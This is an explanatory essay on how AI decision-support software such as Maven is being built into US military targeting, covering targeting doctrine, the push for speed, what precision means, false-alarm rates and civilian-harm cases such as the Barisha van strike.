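# How pressure for speed and precision builds AI recommendations into military targeting

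## How targets are chosen and where decision-support software enters

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, in what order and with what. In the armed forces of the United States and its allies, intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders do this together under a written procedure. Much of the procedure consists of keeping lists of things that forces may strike and places they must leave alone. Armed forces now also use software that searches images, signals and reports for possible targets, ranks them and recommends how to strike them, while a person still makes the decision. Such software is usually called an AI decision-support system.

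The main attraction of decision-support software is speed. A process arranged around the software's output can become the normal way of working, and it is unclear what then happens to the slower deliberation that people used to do before a strike. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe two possible outcomes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Software that sifts raw intelligence could free people for higher-order thinking, or people could rely on it so heavily that the human becomes a "passive approver".

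### The joint targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for operations involving several armed services, describes the US procedure. Only holders of a military access card can open the current manuals online, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of the series. The outline of the procedure has stayed the same, though, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still includes lessons on the phases in the 2018 manual.

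A hypothetical example can show how the six phases of targeting fit together. Suppose a warehouse stands on the edge of a town, 150 metres from a clinic. A satellite image shows lorries backing up to it at night, and an informant reports rockets inside.

Phase 1, called "commander's objectives, guidance and intent", begins before anyone has noticed the warehouse. The joint force commander, who leads all the forces in the operation, states what the campaign is for, which kinds of target matter most and who may approve what. In this example, the commander has put the enemy's rocket supply among the top priorities, so an analyst gives the lorries a second look.

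Analysts do most of the study in phase 2, target development and prioritisation. They begin with the whole system the warehouse belongs to, in this case the factories, stores, lorries and launchers that deliver rockets to the front. They ask how soon the enemy would feel the loss of the warehouse, what reserves exist elsewhere and how quickly repairs would follow. They then open an electronic folder for the warehouse and make a target nomination, a formal proposal to put it on a list. When the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

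The command's intelligence directorate also maintains the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list includes the clinic but not the warehouse. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts have misread the warehouse's function, national intelligence agencies can vet the target, but vetting is optional and its result does not bind the commander. A validation board then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if a strike must meet conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

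Before the warehouse on that list can be struck, an organisation in the force, normally a component such as land or air, has to nominate it again for a particular period. The air component's staff normally merge all the nominations into a single ranked list and draw a line where they expect the aircraft and weapons to run out.

In phase 3, called capabilities analysis, weapons specialists work out what would destroy the rockets. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property, that each option would cause. For the warehouse, these estimates might determine the choice between a large bomb and a small one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no "mechanistic or numeric process" may settle the choice alone. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the region, the defence secretary or the president decides.

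Phase 4 is the commander's decision. Planners assign aircraft and munitions, a joint targeting coordination board normally reviews the ranked list, and the commander or a delegate approves, rejects or amends it. At this point the commander is approving a list, on which the warehouse may be one line among hundreds. Orders then go out to the units, and crews plan and fly the mission in phase 5. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved and whether to repeat it.

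The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in the US military, reviews both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces. Commanders at every level should consult a legal adviser during planning and execution. A separate civil affairs staff section advises on protecting civilians. The United States states in a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) that its own doctrine requires intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets. All of these staff advise the commander, who retains the authority to strike.

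### The kill chain, planned and hurried

Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence that soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting something that might be a target, and fixing means positively identifying it and pinpointing its location. Sensors then track it, and if they lose it, the crew has to fix it again. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, work through the restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Engaging is the strike, and assessing is the first look at the damage. NATO adds a step, "exploit", before the assessment.

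How much thinking is needed during the kill chain depends on what was done before it. If the warehouse has been through phases 1 to 4, the steps mostly confirm decisions that people made earlier. They check that the building is still a rocket store and that the clinic has not moved patients into it. Striking targets that staff studied and scheduled in advance is called deliberate targeting.

The process is slow, taking three or four days from the commander's guidance to the strike even when everything works. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the 72-hour cycle in which the air component turns guidance into sorties. Guidance takes about 12 hours and target development takes 24. Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft takes 30, partly overlapping with target development, and writing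 the orders takes 6. The orders are ready about 12 hours before the flying day begins.

If nobody has a folder on the warehouse and a drone crew watches a rocket launcher drive into it, a strike calls for dynamic targeting, which handles targets that staff found, or whose status changed, too late for the planned schedule. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic". The old terms are perhaps clearer, since the two kinds of targeting differ in timing and the same building can be subject to either.

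For the afternoon strike, staff must fit several days' work into the "target" step. They have to check the no-strike list, estimate the danger to the clinic, confirm that the attack is lawful, clear the airspace and find an aircraft before the launcher leaves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targeting to the same general standards as deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it, so whoever decides what is enough has considerable discretion. The Joint Chiefs also allow staff to work on several steps at once. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may complete most of the chain with much less coordination.

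Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that air planners hold back only a few aircraft for dynamic targeting, so it cannot handle dozens of targets that suddenly become urgent.

### What the software does

Armed forces used computers in targeting long before the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It applies a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and even specialists can find it hard to trace how they get from input to output. The three researchers also object to the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, which is disputed.

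Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions. The table applies them to the warehouse.

| Function | What the software does | At the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in sensor data, images, reports and other material, and links them | Connects the image of the lorries with the informant's report (phase 2, or "find") |
| Generate | Produces findings and suggestions fitted to each user's job | Flags the building as a likely rocket store, ranks it and proposes a unit to strike it (phases 2 to 4, or "find" to "target") |
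| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | Gives a targeting officer one screen with the warehouse, the clinic and the checks still to do (any phase) |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | Drafts and sends the strike order after approval (phases 4 and 5, or "engage") |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same information, filtered by what each may see | Puts the same folder in front of analyst, planner and lawyer (any phase) |
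| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Passes the coordinates to the weapon's control system without retyping (phase 5) |

Much of this work is clerical, and the case for the software is strongest for these tasks. Air planners have recently coordinated target lists in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a mix-up between versions can lead to civilian harm or an attack on friendly forces. A shared folder removes that danger without replacing anyone's judgement. Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that US forces use, does similar clerical work when it sends target data and firing orders to artillery units after a person has approved them.

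"Generate" includes ranking, which determines which buildings an analyst looks at first and, on a busy day, perhaps which ones the analyst looks at all. The software may therefore have shaped the choice before the warehouse reaches the validation board, as Blanchard and Bruun observe of systems that prioritise targets. "Enable" lets users decide whether steps run one after another or side by side, so they can help redesign the decision pathway, which is the fixed order of steps, people and tools through which a possible target becomes a strike or is dropped. An officer who sets up the workflow so that weapon selection no longer waits for the legal review has changed the procedure, even though the manual stays the same.

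Under the six-part definition, a system must perform all of the functions. Blanchard and Bruun use the term more widely, to include tools that perform only one or some of them. This wider usage is more practical because a program that only ranks possible targets can still affect who gets struck.

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff already wanted commanders to automate the steps of the targeting cycle where they could. They also warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise," because users still had to understand targeting themselves.

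### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It acts only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support software can be used in every phase from planning to damage assessment. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the two also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the clinic for the rocket store attacks the clinic unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Protection therefore depends on whether that person can question, correct or ignore the system's output.

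The same equipment can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A decision-support system could also come close to an autonomous weapon in its effect if its users approved everything within seconds, even though the human step would formally remain.

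### What makes a pathway institutionalised

A decision pathway is institutionalised when an organisation staffs it, funds it, teaches it, measures it and expects people to follow it unless they have a reason not to. The existing targeting cycle meets all of these criteria. It has standing boards and directorates. For decades, the US Air Force has written its daily air orders with a system that is a programme of record, meaning it has a formal, continuing place in the budget. Commanders set measures of success in phase 1, and analysts assess the strikes in phase 6.

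The teaching is just as formal. The Joint Targeting School trains staff for ten training days and sets two exams, one on phases 1 and 2 and the other on phases 3 to 6, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. In the seven-hour final exercise, students prepare the briefing a commander would use to approve targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call their manual authoritative and require commanders to follow it unless they judge that "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise".

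Slow procedures become fixed in this way as easily as fast ones. The 72-hour air cycle dates from the Vietnam War, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute its survival to the complexity of the planning and the limits of the available tools. Under this cycle, officers need a reason to use the faster dynamic process, which handles targets that appeared or became urgent too late for the plan. If a software-driven pathway acquired the same staff, budget, courses and measures, the officer who asked for another day to study the warehouse would have to justify the delay.

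## Why militaries want faster targeting

Soldiers who argue for faster targeting often begin with John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a loop of four activities: observe what is happening, orient by working out what it means, decide how to respond, and act. The response changes the situation, so the loop starts again. The enemy is going through the same loop, and if one side finishes sooner, the other reacts to a situation that no longer exists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use Boyd's terms to describe the promise of military AI, saying that armed forces expect it to make the loop both faster and better.

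In the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, people interpret what they have seen during the "orient" step. A force can shorten the loop by interpreting more quickly or by interpreting less. The case for a faster loop also assumes an opponent who reacts, so it applies much better to a missile crew that is about to drive away than to a bridge.

### The hunt for Scud launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, inaccurate ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The launch vehicles drove out of hiding, fired and hid again. According to Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, American planners badly misjudged the timing. They expected one to three hours' warning of each launch, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had told them in December 1990 that a crew would need no more than 60 minutes to launch and that the signs they were counting on would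 not appear. The planners had also assumed that Iraq could seriously threaten Israel only from fixed sites, so they had no plan for hunting mobile launchers.

Once missiles hit Israel, political pressure forced them to improvise one. Coalition aircraft flew 1,460 strikes against Scud-related targets. Half of these hit fixed launch sites or structures that might hide a launcher, and only 15 per cent targeted launchers in the open. Aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers. Kipphut, an Air Force intelligence officer, found no technical evidence that they had destroyed any.

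Slow decisions were only a small part of the problem. Aircrews on patrol saw a Scud take off on 42 occasions, according to the official survey of the air war, which Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen summarised in a passage reprinted in Frontline's *weapons*. The crews located the launcher precisely enough to drop a weapon only eight times. Most launches happened at night, and the aircraft's sensors could not tell a launcher from a tanker lorry. The crews knew roughly where to look within moments of a launch, so quicker approval from headquarters would have helped them less than a better way to identify targets.

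The hunt may still have saved lives. GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive on the war, credits it with cutting launches from five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. Kipphut is more doubtful because launches increased again in the final week, but he accepts that the patrols harassed the Iraqi crews. On 25 February a single missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people and injuring 100.

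### From emergency to doctrine

After the war, all four US armed services set out a procedure for what they called "time-critical targets" in a manual issued in July 1997, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Targeting* (1997). The Joint Chiefs of Staff then included "time-sensitive" targets in the stated scope of an early joint targeting manual. Their 2013 revision moved the subject from the appendices into the main chapters, and in 2018 they added a discussion of how one component, such as the air force, should coordinate when it strikes such targets in another's area. The latest multi-service manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), covers dynamic targeting in every domain of war.

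The U.S. Air Force's current *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a time-sensitive target as one that the joint force commander has validated as needing an immediate response, either because it is valuable and fleeting or because it could gravely endanger friendly forces. The Air Force considers "time-critical" and "time-sensitive" synonymous.

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a special cell in the air operations centre handled time-sensitive targets. General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* that stopping Iraqi missiles and weapons of mass destruction was "our No. 1 mission". *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a report by Orban, an Air Force public affairs sergeant, describes a team of 25 people whose screens showed satellite photographs, maps, weapon stocks and a list of airborne aircraft.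 One officer in the cell said it had got support to special forces teams within two to three minutes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special*, aircraft hit some newly found targets in as little as five minutes.

The team still made checks before each strike. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), another military press report, describes how its members estimated the danger to civilians and looked for a weapon that would reduce it. Legal review also continued. Someone who helped set up the process said, in an account reprinted in a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that the review was "much accelerated" and that the targets fitted criteria worked out beforehand. So part of the speed came from deliberating early. The Air Force still recommends that commanders settle their priorities and acceptable risks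 before a target appears, so that fewer questions remain when it does.

The cell handled only a small part of the war. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary, lists 156 time-sensitive missions: 102 against weapons of mass destruction, 50 against leaders and 4 against terrorists. Crews already in the air flew another 686 missions against other dynamic targets. Over the same month, the coalition struck nearly 20,000 aim points. About 15,600 of those were for close air support or for "killbox" missions, in which pilots attack enemy forces inside a marked area. So for much of the bombing, the daily plan assigned an aircraft but not an exact target.

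### A planning cycle with a clock

Targets that need a place in the daily plan go through the 72-hour air tasking cycle. Air planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day starts and finish the master attack plan about 24 hours before it. A new cycle starts every day, and the Air Force is usually working on five daily orders at once: one being assessed, one being flown and three being prepared.

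If staff approve a target an hour before the lock, aircraft will strike it 37 to 61 hours later. If they approve it an hour after the lock, it goes onto the next day's list and the wait becomes 59 to 83 hours, unless someone treats it as a dynamic target. Planners resist late additions because moving one bomber can also mean moving its tanker, its escort and the missions that depend on them.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that one of them saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion, repeatedly get frustrated that it took three or four days to strike a couple of dozen known targets that had just become priorities. The two researchers examined each stage of the targeting cycle to see where decision-support software could help.

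| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What software could change, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | They did not examine this stage |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A significant saving, with no figure |
| Choosing weapons | Within 48 to 18 | Faster collection of information, while experienced staff still plan the missions |
| Allocating aircraft | Within 48 to 18 | A few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18 |
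| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Only the time staff need to review and approve, instead of 6 hours |

These are projections for software that does not yet exist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base them on the Army's experience with Maven Smart System and on parcel companies' scheduling programs. The 12-to-18-hour baseline comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, and there is no estimate of how long the whole cycle would take with the new software. The data may be harder to get than the software. To assign a particular missile, for instance, a program needs data on which pilots are currently qualified to fire it, and often only their squadron has that information.

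In the estimates for both allocation and writing orders, most of the time left over is spent by people checking the result. An hour of checking is easy to overlook in a stage that takes six hours. If software produces the orders in minutes, that hour is nearly the whole delay, and it becomes the obvious thing to cut. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this among their risks, warning that leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people a judgement call needs. They also point out, when discussing ammunition supply, that planners could spend the saved time comparing more options. The software does not determine whether a headquarters will cut the checking or compare more options.

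Senior officers have mostly promoted AI tools for their speed. In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that these tools could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

### Rivals who are also speeding up

In Boyd's loop, a force's speed matters relative to its opponent's, so a force that is fast enough today may be too slow once its opponent gets faster. The U.S. Air Force opens its targeting doctrine with this worry, telling its members to prepare for a world in which adversaries increasingly challenge their "decision advantage".

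The Chinese military press follows the American effort closely. In October 2026 Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin wrote about Maven for the armed forces' newspaper and website, in 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"). They trace Maven to American frustration with slow intelligence processing, data divided between the services and long decision chains. They say it has grown from an experimental image-recognition tool into standing infrastructure for joint command. Drawing on foreign media reports, they credit it with sorting through more than a thousand key targets in Iran and cutting the kill chain to minutes.

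Zhang and Li also see drawbacks. They expect Maven to be less accurate and make more misjudgements under heavy jamming, among buildings and against camouflage. They also warn, much as Western critics do, that at a high tempo the volume of output could overload commanders and make their decisions less efficient.

Zhang and Li's article illustrates how rivalry adds pressure, though it is only one newspaper article about American plans and not a statement of Chinese doctrine. A foreign officer who reads that the Americans now need only minutes can adopt that figure as the standard to beat. It is much harder for that officer to learn how many of those strikes hit the right targets, or what checking the Americans gave up to reach that speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that China is experimenting with its own decision-support software, so American officers face the same uncertainty about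 China.

### When minutes decide the outcome

Minutes matter when a launcher is about to fire or troops are under attack. Orban recounts how a B-1 bomber on its way home in 2003 struck a leadership target and then turned back to help American soldiers under attack by Iraq's Republican Guard, a response that would have been impossible under a 72-hour plan.

How long the opportunity to strike a target will last is a better guide to its urgency than whether the target can move. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. The opportunity to strike a factory or a headquarters may last weeks, but a bridge becomes urgent if an enemy column is about to cross it. Planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets in the ordinary way.

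Franks's couple of dozen targets probably belonged to this slower group. They were already known, and staff had developed them beforehand, so waiting mainly upset the timing of the campaign. Faster scheduling would have helped without requiring staff to think less about the targets. This is perhaps the best argument for speeding up the air tasking cycle, and it does not require anyone to decide more quickly whether a building is a lawful target.

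The Air Force acknowledges that commanders also label targets "time-sensitive" when they are important but not urgent, such as a higher headquarters or a communications node. It warns that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike, and it has introduced a separate term, "JFC-critical target", for the important ones. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's joint targeting doctrine, commanders may have to accept more risk to engage a time-sensitive target. The Air Force says dynamic targeting can involve less thought about fuses and the direction of attack, a less suitable bomb, weaker protection for the aircrew and more danger to civilians. Mislabeling a target that could wait can therefore lead commanders to accept risks they have no reason to take.

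Anisha Mohammed, an Oxford undergraduate, argues more broadly in the Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* that once fast systems are normal, people start to treat delay as incompetence. Mohammed offers no measurements, but the Air Force's trouble with its own label suggests the worry is realistic.

### Fast strikes and successful campaigns

As in the Scud hunt, US forces in the 2003 Iraq war could reach a place quickly without knowing well enough who or what was there. On 19 March, F-117 aircraft bombed Dora Farms, where new intelligence had placed Saddam Hussein. Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, notes that the attack reversed the war plan, which called for ground forces to move before the air campaign began. Saddam was not there, and the only real result was a day of confusion about whether he was alive. Human Rights Watch (2006) counted more than 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders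 during the air war, close to the Air Force's figure, and found that none had killed its intended target. The strikes relied on intercepted satellite phone calls and on supporting intelligence that proved inadequate.

Kipphut's comparison with the Second World War also suggests that attacking the whole missile system achieves more than hunting for missiles that are ready to fire. The Allies flew almost 69,000 strike sorties against Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles. Months of attacks on research sites, factories, transport and launch sites delayed the first launches by three to six months, long enough for the Normandy landings to go ahead. Once the launches began, bombing failed to suppress them, and the Germans averaged just over 80 a day in the summer of 1944.

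The U.S. Air Force calls it "blind target servicing" when staff lose sight of why they are striking targets. The temptation was visible in 2003, when Captain Dave Doss of the time-sensitive cell told Orban that the goal was to send crews home with no bombs left under their wings. Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia raise the same concern about the 2026 war with Iran in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a rate they consider unprecedented for U.S. precision strikes, but that count does not show whether the war's aims are any closer. They argue that such efficiency must not replace deliberate, lawful strategy.

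Defenders of speed reply that delay also kills people. Air Force doctrine requires commanders to weigh the dangers of a hurried strike against the danger of losing the target and the harm it may then do to friendly forces. Dhahran shows how much harm a single missed launcher can do, although crews in that war mostly failed to find the launchers at all, and faster permission would not have changed that. The argument for speed is much stronger for soldiers under fire, who know that someone is shooting at them and usually know from where. It is weak for the leadership strikes of 2003, in which dozens of civilians died because the coalition attacked before it had established who was in the building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*.

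## What precision means and whether AI delivers it

Armed forces expect AI to make strikes more precise as well as faster, but "precision" can mean at least three things: the weapon lands where the crew aimed it, the target is what the analysts said it was, or the information behind the strike is still true when the weapon arrives. Better guidance improves only the first of these.

Suppose a guided bomb goes through the middle of a warehouse roof, where it was aimed. If an informant lied about rockets being stored there and the building held flour, the bomb was accurate but the identification was wrong. If the building held rockets until Tuesday and families moved in on Wednesday, the analysts had identified it correctly but nobody checked again before the strike.

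In a hidden Pentagon archive, The New York Times found cases of accurate strikes on the wrong people. In early 2017, US forces mistook a dark car at an intersection in west Mosul for a car bomb, and an American aircraft hit it. The car was carrying Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting. The strike killed them and three other civilians. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces hit a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into an Islamic State position, and a military review found that the object was a child.

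On the third meaning of precision, law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that outdated data may have contributed to the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

### Suchman's argument

Lucy Suchman, who studies technology at Lancaster University, argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that the case for automated targeting confuses the first two meanings. She separates how accurately a weapon hits its designated target from what makes something a legitimate target. Greater accuracy in hitting targets cannot settle whether they are legitimate, yet officials use it to reassure people that they are. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that arguably no earlier weapon had been better than the armed drone for distinguishing a terrorist from innocent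 civilians. A drone's cameras let its crew watch a person for longer, but someone still has to decide what makes that person a terrorist.

Suchman argues that when fighters wear no uniform, analysts identify them largely by profile, and association with a suspect category can be enough. Software suits this method because it can treat activity as movement, and movement as changes between video frames. But people choose the categories and label the examples. Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in April 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically, started with 38 categories and 150,000 hand-labelled images. Suchman asks what the profile of an "ISIS pickup truck" could be. A model trained on such labels would repeat the labellers' assumptions much faster, and Suchman fears that people will treat the speed as proof that the analysis is sound.

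Suchman supports the argument with figures from Pakistan, where the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 3,341 deaths in US drone strikes between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 52 of the dead as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It listed the remaining 2,565, more than three quarters of the total, as "other". These figures show that outsiders could not establish who most of the dead were, but they do not prove that most were civilians. They also predate Maven, so they are evidence about identification in general, not about AI.

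Suchman concludes that there is "no technological solution to this problem". This is persuasive for a man in ordinary clothes, whose status as a civilian or combatant depends on facts that no camera records, but much less so for a missile launcher. In the 1991 Scud hunt, the aircraft's sensors could not distinguish a launcher from a tanker lorry, and software able to do so would have improved the identification itself.

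### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose sensors over a town and its surroundings pick up 100,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The detector finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It therefore flags 90 real targets and 999 other objects, so only about 8 per cent of its 1,089 flags are correct.

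The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of objects that are real targets, s is the share of real targets that the detector finds, and f is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. In the town, p is 0.001, so false alarms far outnumber real finds. A manufacturer could still truthfully call the detector 99 per cent accurate, since it classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 objects correctly.

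The same detector would do very well over an armoured column. If 500 of 1,000 objects there were real targets, it would flag 450 of them and 5 other objects, so about 99 per cent of its flags would be right. Tests against massed armour are therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a town.

A second check can help a great deal, depending on how staff use it and what kinds of mistakes it makes. The error rates in this table are invented to show the effect.

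| Check in the town | Real targets left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| A second sensor with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes; both must flag the object | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| The same two sensors; a flag from either is enough | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| A second sensor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms; both must flag the object | 81 | 500 | 14% |
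| A careful person who keeps 95% of real targets and rejects 90% of false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| A hurried person who keeps 95% of real targets and rejects half of the false alarms | 86 | 500 | 15% |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses nine more real targets. A commander desperate not to miss a launcher may prefer to act on a flag from either sensor, and then more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

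The 89 per cent also depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. A radar might reject a shadow that fooled a camera, but two image models trained on the same footage would probably share many errors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns that armed forces chain algorithms together, so each one builds on the flaws of the last, and that people tend to accept the result without corroborating it. A person who sees only the image that the detector has marked is not a fully independent check either. Checking 1,089 flags properly would also take about 18 hours, at a minute each.

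The published figures on Maven are hard to fit into this scheme. Lawfare's review of *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that the software's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Other accounts of the book put the first models' "detection accuracy" in unfamiliar terrain below 30 per cent, and at times below 10. A figure of 30 per cent would be better than that of the detector in the town if it means the share of flags that were right, but far worse if it means the share of objects that the software found. The same question about what is being measured applies to the 10 per cent error rate that Common Dreams repeats for Israel's Lavender system.

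Better figures may exist in secret. In a later essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* (Issues in Science and Technology), Suchman complains that neither the Pentagon nor its allies publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether their systems work. Secret figures can also be wrong. Khlaaf told PBS that an Air Force targeting model fell short of the 90 per cent accuracy the service believed it had.

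### Software that looks for civilians

False alarms do far less damage when the software is used to find reasons not to strike. Suppose staff have approved 100 strikes without knowing that civilians are close to 10 of the targets. A detector with the same error rates as before would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly raise the alarm at about 1 of the other 90. Roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be right, and the false alarm would usually only delay a strike. It would still miss the civilians near one target, so people would have to keep checking for civilians themselves.

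In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson described a case in which US forces were about to strike when a farmer walked across a field. The software detected the farmer very quickly, while the people watching took about 40 seconds. They called off the strike in time, so the software did not save anyone, but the delay could have been fatal if a missile had already been in the air. Manson also described software that could pick out US Marines during a fight, so that commanders could confirm the Marines were safe before calling in a missile.

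People get tired, and they make terrible identification errors even without AI. The Mosul and Ramadi strikes happened before US forces used Maven in the field. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the project, believed machines would help people do better. According to Manson's account on Democracy Now!, Cukor won over the leaders of Clarifai, a New York AI company, by arguing that greater precision and accuracy would improve results on the battlefield.

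Software may be even more useful for checking lists than for watching video. A program could compare every nominated target with the no-strike list each time either one changed, and warn staff when the newest photograph of a building was years old. People can do this for a few dozen targets, but hardly for several thousand every night. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the blogger benvanroo complains that after Minab everyone asked whether AI had caused the disaster and nobody asked whether it could prevent the next one. The question about prevention is fair, and checking for old data is directly relevant to the third meaning of precision.

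The farmer and the Marines are anecdotes from people who were building or promoting the system, and nobody has published how many strikes the software stopped or how many it prompted. In the same interview, Manson described early models that mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, as well as "algorithmic drift", in which a model becomes less accurate over time. Dorsey and Moffett also object that developers have optimised targeting systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets, not to reduce civilian harm. Software can protect civilians in the way its defenders describe only if somebody builds it for that purpose and its warnings can stop a strike.

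### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The detection led the ground commander to call in an attack.

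The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

The US military denied harming civilians, saying the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR sued for the Pentagon's confidential report on the strike and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). Troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. and let it drive 165 metres towards American soldiers. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot reported secondary explosions, which would suggest the van was carrying weapons, but investigators could not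 establish what had exploded.

NPR found that the Pentagon had no evidence the men were combatants beyond the troops' split-second judgement, and that it apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst had recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the dead counted as combatants. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, found no record that anyone wrote one. Central Command told NPR that it had "deemed the civilian casualty allegations not credible". The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results.

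If Barakat's account is true, the software and the weapons both worked as intended, since the software detected a real vehicle and the aircraft hit it. The error came in between, when people decided within about a minute that the van was hostile. Barisha would therefore count as a success in a detector's accuracy score. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, considers it a case of misidentification, one of many over 20 years. Nobody can say whether the soldiers would have spotted the van without the software, but earlier detection helps civilians only if the crew uses the extra time to identify them.

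### How the promise of precision permits more strikes

Accurate weapons can also lead commanders to approve strikes they would otherwise reject. A large bomb on the warehouse might put the clinic at too much risk, but a small guided bomb brings the expected harm below the limit, so the strike can go ahead. The smaller bomb is good for the clinic, particularly if the alternative was a heavier attack. But whichever bomb is used, the calculation assumes the informant is right that the building is a rocket store.

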